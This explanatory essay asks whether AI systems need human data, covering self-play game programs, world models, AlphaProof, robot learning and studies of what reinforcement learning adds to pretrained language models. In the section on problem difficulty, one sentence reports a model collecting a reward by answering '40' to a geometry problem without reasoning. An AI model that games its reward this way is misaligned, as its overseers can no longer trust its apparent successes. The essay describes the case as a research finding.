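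Combining skills is harder than copying one. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that older methods, such as averaging the specialists' weights, have a see-saw effect, where an improvement in one area can make another worse. Learning from several teachers can also erase what the pupil had already learned. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra addressed this by using an earlier version of the model as an extra teacher for subjects that no specialist covered. The method in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges the specialists' weights first, then uses the specialists to correct the merged model. Merging is possible because these specialists all came from one base checkpoint, a common starting point that two animals that learned different things don't have.

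Slow learning is also more practical when the result is easy to copy. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI systems have become much better at learning from little data in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly given them wider and better data. An animal that needed a million attempts to learn to find food would starve, but a company can pay for a million attempts once and release a system with the skill built in for every user.

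## Whether systems that start from nothing can succeed outside games

Learning by trial and error is practical when failures do little harm, and few failures do less harm than losing a computer game. Most of the evidence on learning without human examples therefore comes from DeepMind's game-playing programs. Later systems applied similar methods to mathematics, software and robotics, usually with more human help.

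### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to imitate expert moves. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win.
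2. A tree search explores what might follow. It runs 1,600 simulated lines of play in about 0.4 seconds, using the network to decide which lines look promising.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search examined most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training changes the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates come closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search.

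At each branch, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the network's probability for the move. T is the total number of simulations from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and T is 100. Move A has P = 0.6, N = 90 and Q = 0.50, so it scores about 0.57. Move B has P = 0.1, N = 10 and Q = 0.52, so it scores about 0.61 and the search tries it next. If B ends up with three quarters of the simulations, training pushes the network's probability for B from 0.1 towards 0.75.

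This loop avoids the cold-start problem. Even when both sides play at random, one of them wins, so the program can learn from its first game. Its opponent then improves as fast as it does, so the result stays uncertain and therefore informative. The search also supplies a target for every move, so the program gets much more than one bit of information per game.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, but had started from human games and used some handcrafted features.

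Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to predict expert moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. This comparison isolates the effect of human games much better than one between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, because both networks had the same architecture. Master is closer to what AI companies do with language models, since it learned first by imitation and then by practice. Its defeat suggests that starting from human games gave no lasting benefit in Go, though Master's handcrafted features make this less certain.

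AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

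A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It also won 91% of its games against a champion shogi program and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing program could be both general (here, one method for three board games) and strong.

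### What the engineers still built in

DeepMind described these programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus objected that the engineers had supplied the rules, the tree search, the layout of the board and a convolutional network. AlphaGo Zero also had built-in knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position. The engineers left this out of AlphaZero because chess lacks the same symmetry. Each trained program could play only one game, on one size of board.

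DeepMind had listed most of these items itself, so the dispute is about how much they matter. Its own measurements support Marcus's argument. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, but its network without the search was rated only 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015. When the team trained old and new network designs on the same games, two design improvements added about 600 points each. Self-play therefore needed both a good search and a good network to reach this level.

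However, these parts are fairly general. The network design came from image recognition, and tree search works in many games. Both are more like the general-purpose parts of a transformer than the innate concepts of object and cause that Marcus recommends.

Marcus also thought DeepMind was unlikely to match its results if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. He predicted that a system for both board games and Atari video games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either one alone.

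*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which tested both predictions. AlphaZero's search used the real rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero learned a substitute for those rules, with three parts. The first turns what the program observes into a list of numbers called a "hidden state". The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate the best moves and the likely result. Training compared these predictions with what happened over the next five real moves. The hidden state didn't have to resemble a board, so the program could represent the game in any way that helped it choose moves.

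| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of human play | None | None | None |
| Rules inside the search | Built in | Built in | Learned |
| Legal moves in the current position | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Tree search | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Convolutional network | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | Built in | Not used | Not used |

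MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, a record at the time. Marcus's first prediction was therefore wrong about the rules. His second was partly right, because MuZero had less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero but more machinery than DeepMind's original Atari system, which had no tree search.

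Tree search helped MuZero learn the game Ms. Pac-Man. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its search-based training with a standard method, the program learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. Marcus had said he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent learned as well in a similar time. MuZero doesn't test that claim because it kept convolution.

MuZero also learned the rules only in a limited sense. The real game still supplied the legal moves at each turn and determined when play ended and what the score was. The main Atari results took 20 billion frames of practice, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version designed to need less practice used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of about seven times the human score.

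### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is still a game, but much less orderly than chess. Each session takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and the player sees only part of it. To find a diamond, a player must obtain 12 items in sequence, including the tools needed to mine the later ones. Experienced players take about 20 minutes.

DreamerV3 was the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its three networks. A world model learns from stored experience to predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. An actor practises in 16-step sequences that the world model generates. A critic estimates the reward beyond those steps, so that the actor also accounts for longer-term reward.

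Every DreamerV3 agent that the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. That is about 58 days of play at normal speed, and it took nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier system, VPT, learned first by imitating human players and then by reinforcement learning, and its training used 720 processors for nine days. DreamerV3 also worked with the same settings on more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots.

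DreamerV3 supports Sutton's answer to the cold-start problem, which is that an agent learns from everything it senses, not only from reward. The team switched off learning signals in turn and found that performance depended mostly on the world model learning to reconstruct its observations. Reward signals mattered less in shaping the model's representation of the game.

Rewards for items along the way helped guide the agents to the diamond. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break them. Scientific American (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jeff Clune sees killing the Ender Dragon as a bigger target than finding diamonds.

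According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds from recordings, without interacting with the game during training. Most of its knowledge came from videos that didn't show which keys the player had pressed, and it needed only a small amount of footage that did. Its world model still has a short memory and makes mistakes about what the player is carrying. Even so, recordings make more sense than fresh experience where trials are slow or dangerous. The paper suggests pretraining on general internet videos next.

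### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Engineers wrote the rules by which DreamerV3 and MuZero learn. Marcus counts a system's learning rule among its innate features, but a DeepMind team showed that a machine can learn much of this rule too. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's method, which uses two loops. In the inner loop, many agents play different games, and a shared rule determines how each agent changes its policy and predictions in response to experience. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that agents using it earn more reward.

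The team didn't specify what the agents should predict, but the predictions that emerged gave information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and moments when an agent would be unsure what to do.

Disco57, the version trained on 57 Atari games, outperformed the learning rules designed by people. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human tester scores 1. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games it hadn't encountered. Disco103, trained on a more varied set of environments, did even better.

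People still chose the games, the rewards, the networks and the method for improving the rule. An agent that starts a new game with Disco57 also has its learning rule built in, although the rule came from the experience of earlier agents. The new agent inherits a way of learning, as happens through evolution in Patel's comparison.

### How much human help AlphaProof had

In Silver and Sutton's account, AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe much more human input:

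1. AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a library for the proof checker Lean.
3. A separate language model, based on Google's Gemini, translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a tree search like AlphaZero's. Lean checked the attempts, and the network learned from the successful ones.

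The figure of 100,000 human proofs is plausible, since that many short proofs could supply 300,000 steps. The figure of 100 million generated proofs is harder to check. The 80 million statements are problems, so AlphaProof would have had to prove some of them more than once to reach that total. More importantly, Silver and Sutton's summary leaves out both the million problems and the pretraining, which Hubert and colleagues call "an essential foundation".

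A system learning Go doesn't need a supply of problems, because every game starts from the same empty board and self-play produces the later positions. Mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems translated into formal language. The translations didn't have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and can learn from.

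Reinforcement learning added a lot to this human start. During about 80,000 chip-days of training, AlphaProof improved steadily on three sets of problems it hadn't trained on. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) with only 300 search simulations per problem, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more search. For the hardest problems, it practised on variants of each one before trying again. This raised the share it solved by about 15 percentage points on two of the test sets, compared with 12 chip-hours of search alone.

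At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with another system that handled geometry, it earned a score equivalent to a silver medal, although the computing took several days. These results are good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond the proofs it imitated. They don't show what AlphaProof could have achieved without pretraining, since even the earliest version in the comparison had already been through the first two stages.

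AlphaDev came closer to starting from nothing on a practical task. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) treated writing a sorting routine as a single-player game, and AlphaDev found routines that nobody had known. Sorting is unusually easy to turn into a game, because a computer can check whether a short program sorts correctly and measure how fast it runs.

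### Robots that learn by practice

Some robots have learned physical skills from scratch. In "DayDreamer" (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues used a version of Dreamer to train a real four-legged robot without a simulator or demonstrations. In about an hour it learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. When the researchers started pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or quickly roll back onto its feet.

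Handling objects is harder, and recent robots usually begin with human help. In "Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning" (2025), Jianlan Luo and colleagues gave real robots some demonstrations, let them practise, and had a person correct them when they went wrong. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as fitting parts onto a computer motherboard. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots using earlier methods and worked 1.8 times as fast.

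In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied practice to a much broader model, π*0.6. This vision-language-action model builds on a network pretrained on images and text, and learns to turn camera images and instructions into movements. As the robot works, a second network estimates how close it is to finishing the task. Training uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, and the robot is later prompted to produce the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this method more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed and roughly halved its failures.

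If a robot has learned only by imitation, a small error can put it in a situation that its demonstrations didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Even if errors didn't compound in this way, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If the robot also practises, it encounters its own typical mistakes and can learn to recover from them.

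The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that pretrained models give robots knowledge from internet data, which helps them handle unfamiliar objects, differently worded instructions and new layouts. Earlier robots could be very dexterous at a single task in controlled conditions, but failed when conditions changed. So far, pretraining seems to provide most of a robot's ability to handle varied situations, while practice makes it faster and more reliable at particular tasks.

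The survey also ranks robots from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where a robot can work almost anywhere. At level 3, a robot can carry out varied tasks with several steps, but a person must be ready to step in when asked. At level 4, it would work through long assignments with nobody on site to help. The survey found no evidence of sustained level 4 operation across a broad range of work.

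### Conditions the successes share

The successes all had fast, repeatable trials. A robot that makes one attempt every 30 seconds, day and night, makes about a million in a year, while AlphaZero averaged nearly five million games of chess an hour. Robots have learned from far fewer attempts by starting from demonstrations or practising one narrow skill. A world model can also replace some real attempts with simulated ones.

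They also had a clear score and could fail safely. A game has a winner, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and neither a lost game nor a rejected proof hurts anyone. Medical treatment has none of these advantages, since results may take months, doctors may disagree about what counts as success, and a bad experiment can injure a patient.

A less obvious condition is that the learner could achieve some success at every stage. In Go, it always played an opponent of equal strength. Minecraft had rewards for simpler items, and AlphaProof could practise on easier variants of a hard problem. Where no such steps exist, someone has to design them or provide examples, which reintroduces human knowledge.

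No system trained without human data had shown broad ability by December 2026. The training methods have become more general than the systems they produce. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks but had to learn each one from scratch. Hafner and colleagues named a single world model for many domains as a future goal.

DeepMind's "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" (2021) comes closest to being an exception. The team trained agents without human examples on about 700,000 games in simulated worlds of ramps, blocks and coloured objects. A single agent could then handle games it had never played, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But those games took place in the same kind of simple world, and the agent's training could not have taught it to read a contract or cook a meal.

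This lack of broad ability is only moderate evidence that human data is necessary, because companies have put far more money into language models than into systems that start from nothing. The companies that Silver and Sutton founded may provide a better test, but both are still new.

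## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a pretrained model

AlphaZero learned without human examples, but most AI companies now pretrain a language model on human records and then train it with verifiable rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this later stage teaches the model to do things it couldn't do before or only makes it more likely to do what it had already learned from text. In the second case, human records would still be the main source of ability, however much trial and error followed.

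### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers started from their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Each training step went as follows:

1. The training program picked 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.
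2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, with its reasoning first and its answer last.
3. A set of fixed rules gave each attempt a reward for a correct answer (or for code that passed its tests) and another for following the required layout.
4. The algorithm, known as GRPO, compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
5. It changed the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

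The comparison in step 4 uses a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and the layout is always right. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes strongly. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, which is the cold-start problem again.

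Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, on the first attempt. After 10,400 steps it solved 77.9%, well above the average human entrant. When the developers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, it solved 86.7%. The model also changed in ways the developers had not directly rewarded. Its answers became much longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

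DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers therefore trained the main model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning, and added more supervised training later.

The effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the difficulty of the training problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted problems by how often a small model solved them in eight attempts. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, and training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set. Very hard problems sometimes made the model worse, because the few rewarded attempts were often lucky. In one case, the model earned a reward by answering "40" to a geometry problem without reasoning.

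### How much training effort goes into it

The public figures are patchy, but they all suggest a large increase in the amount of reinforcement learning since DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* gives the clearest figures. Cursor did 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model, and all the training after pretraining used more computing than pretraining had. Cursor builds on other companies' models, though, so its division of computing may not be typical of companies that do their own pretraining.

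The share also depends on whether one counts arithmetic operations or money. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the chips' time goes to generating attempts. At the middle of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. A company that split its operations equally between the two stages would spend two thirds of the money on reinforcement learning.

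For the largest companies, the evidence is less direct. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, about 18 months of improvement came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that frontier training of this kind is quickly moving out of reach for outsiders, as pretraining had by early 2023. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but that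 figure does not separate pretraining from later training.

### What many attempts reveal

To find out whether a trained model can do anything its base model couldn't, researchers usually let both try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a probability p = 0.01 of solving each problem on a test, and reinforcement learning raises p to 0.6 on four fifths of the problems and lowers it to 0 on the rest. The model's score on the test is the average of p over all the problems.

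| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 48% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model solves more problems on the first try, but the base model overtakes it at about 160 attempts per problem. The trained model can no longer solve a fifth of the problems, while the base model can still solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts.

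A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write out any proof that exists. The claim that a base model could already solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Guessing can also raise pass@k scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random for each attempt would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

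### The case that the ability was already there

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In almost every comparison, the trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

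Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning to see how many of its correct answers were luck. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for five of the six hardest AIME problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. They concluded that reinforcement learning made models find correct solutions more reliably but didn't give them new ways of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

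Later studies examined what reinforcement learning changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But a single random attempt also succeeded 23.5% of the time, so the problems were not far beyond the base model's ability.

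Du and colleagues also tracked the model's internal signals during training and found that the ones that grew were mostly about layout, such as where a new step begins. When they added these signals by hand to the model from before reinforcement learning, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% achieved by reinforcement learning. Much of the early improvement came from presenting answers so that the grading program could find them.

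A base model can sometimes match its reinforcement-learning-trained version if its answers start with the right two tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had made that opening more common, and after those two tokens the two models' next-token predictions mostly matched.

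The researchers traced the effect to the last part of pretraining, where 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Answers that began with "Chicken" were then correct 37.2% of the time, up from 2.4%.

Those artificial examples complicate the argument about human records. Other language models presumably wrote them, and some of those models had probably been through reinforcement learning. A base model of 2026 may therefore have learned to reason in pretraining, but from text that an earlier system learned to write by trial and error. Even if reinforcement learning added little to this particular model, its ability to reason didn't necessarily come from people.

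On harder problems, how the answer begins matters less. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright" raised its score only to 13.2%. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, which is about nine tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning.

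The base model could write 96% of each answer, so it had most of the ability it needed. But a method that only strengthened the base model's existing tendencies gave no consistent improvement on these problems, and neither did fixed rules for inserting words such as "wait". The trained model had learned to make a small number of choices well, and nobody has found a simple way to get the same choices from the base model alone.

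Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model knew beforehand. They invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers, so that ordinary mathematical knowledge was little help. Some problems were easiest to solve forwards, by applying each operation in turn, and others backwards, by starting from the result and undoing each operation. They taught one group of models to work forwards, another backwards, and a third both ways. All three groups solved about 80% of short problems.

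After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only ones at about 50%. Models taught both strategies exceeded 95%, mainly because they learned which one suited each problem. No model taught only one strategy discovered the other. This is probably the cleanest evidence for the sceptical view, though it comes from one small model and at most 1,000 training steps.

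### The case for new abilities

Longer training may give different results. NVIDIA's ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") trained a model for many more steps than usual. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) recounts the developers' argument that the trained model could solve some problems the base model hadn't solved even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA has since introduced a follow-up, BroRL, which makes more attempts at each problem to get past the point where longer training stops helping.

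Du and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. When they continued training for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, the share of correct answers, ignoring layout, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The layout had changed mostly within the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. Studies that stop after a few hundred steps may therefore miss much of the improvement in reasoning.

Experiments with invented tasks give stronger evidence, because researchers can control what the model has seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tac" and then "ttac". The model learned the individual functions by next-token prediction, then practised combining them by reinforcement learning.

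The model learned to handle combinations of functions it had never seen, including ones with more functions than any it had practiced. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues attribute the results of comparisons like Yue's to the use of problems that the base model already solves fairly often, which leave little new for it to learn through reinforcement learning.

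Abdulsalam and colleagues went further and controlled everything the model had learned by training a small network from scratch on rules for shortening strings. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Reinforcement learning rewarded the network only for reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems needed more steps than the network had room to write, so it had to find shortcuts.

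At first, reinforcement learning only made the network better at applying the rules it knew. After about 5,000 rounds, the network increasingly combined rules into single moves, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". These combined moves had never appeared as single moves in its earlier training, but by about 12,500 rounds they were more common than moves that applied one rule. On the two hardest levels, the network solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem before reinforcement learning, but regularly solved problems within 16 attempts afterward.

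The untrained network might have solved some of these problems if allowed longer outputs, since it already had all the rules. Every useful shortcut was also equivalent to a series of those rules, so the network learned new procedures by combining existing rules. A larger pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, did the same when it learned to simplify logic circuits, and it could apply its new shortcuts to different variables.

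*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found a similar ability in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to use more numbers than they had practised with and to produce expressions with structures they had never seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) sooner than nested ones, and still had trouble with forms such as a − (b × (c + d)).

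*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict these findings. Its models practised two mathematical skills separately and became good at each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. They scored close to zero on problems that called for a new strategy. The results probably differ because *OMEGA*'s training included no problems that combined the two skills. Yuan's models also failed to combine functions when they had practised only single ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practising those skills individually may not be enough for tasks that combine them. This favours training a coding agent on whole jobs over drilling it in searching files or running tests.

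### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu proposes two measurements for each kind of task. One is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution in a practical number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each step when someone tells it which step to take. They give three main cases:

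- **Amplification.** The model can do the steps and sometimes solves the whole problem. Reinforcement learning makes it succeed more often, as Yue and colleagues found.
- **Composition-limited.** The model can do the steps but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning may teach it to, if it succeeds often enough to earn some reward.
- **Acquisition-limited.** The model can't do some of the steps. It usually needs more pretraining or worked examples first.

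Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. The models received different training beforehand, then the same 150 rounds of reinforcement learning. The table shows their first-attempt success before and after reinforcement learning.

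| Training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed sequences | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed sequences | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

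Two of the three models had mastered both operations but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. The third, Gemma, did learn. Qu found that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

The results support measuring the rate of complete solutions, a numerical version of the old cold-start condition, better than they support testing individual steps. Models trained on G only within mixed sequences almost always failed to perform G alone, yet they improved a lot with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the test of individual steps hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't. Qu's scheme still explains why careful experiments gave opposite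 answers. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that base models could sometimes solve, while Yuan and colleagues tested combinations whose parts the model knew but hadn't learned to combine.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Most of these experiments used puzzles or school mathematics and models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In 2026, much larger systems solved problems that no person had solved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), an internal OpenAI model in May disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. By July someone had used Anthropic's Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician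 Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these open research questions, with little of the repeated prompting that base models rely on in pass@k tests.

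The models can't have memorised these solutions, because nobody had written them down. But to show that reinforcement learning was responsible, one would have to give the same problems to the base models, and no such comparison is public. Little is known about how the companies trained these systems. SemiAnalysis' account of the GPT-5 series suggests that OpenAI used reinforcement learning heavily, but it also reports that the company had fixed its pretraining problems, so later models may have improved for both reasons.

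Long thinking may also explain part of the systems' success. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some recent models keep improving when given far more computing for a task than they ever had in training. Reinforcement learning probably helps models learn to use that extra computing, since it rewards long chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of computing at the time of use, although it calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

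A calculation shows how both sides could be right about these proofs. Suppose a proof takes 200 correct decisions in a row, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises that rate to 99%, the model will complete the proof in about 13% of attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now prove a theorem that the base model would never have proved in practice. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. Still, the longer the task, the less it matters whether one calls the improvement amplification or a new ability.

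For this reason, the small studies are poor evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, but better evidence about how it works. It mostly selects, strengthens and combines what a model has already learned, and it can't begin unless the model occasionally succeeds. The mathematical results are consistent with this, and suggest that combining known steps can achieve a great deal.

Regardless of how the companies trained these models, Sutton could reply with the distinction he drew for Patel between mathematics and learning about the empirical world. A proof follows from its assumptions, so a system can work on it for days without new information, but whether a new drug is safe doesn't follow from anything in the system's training data.

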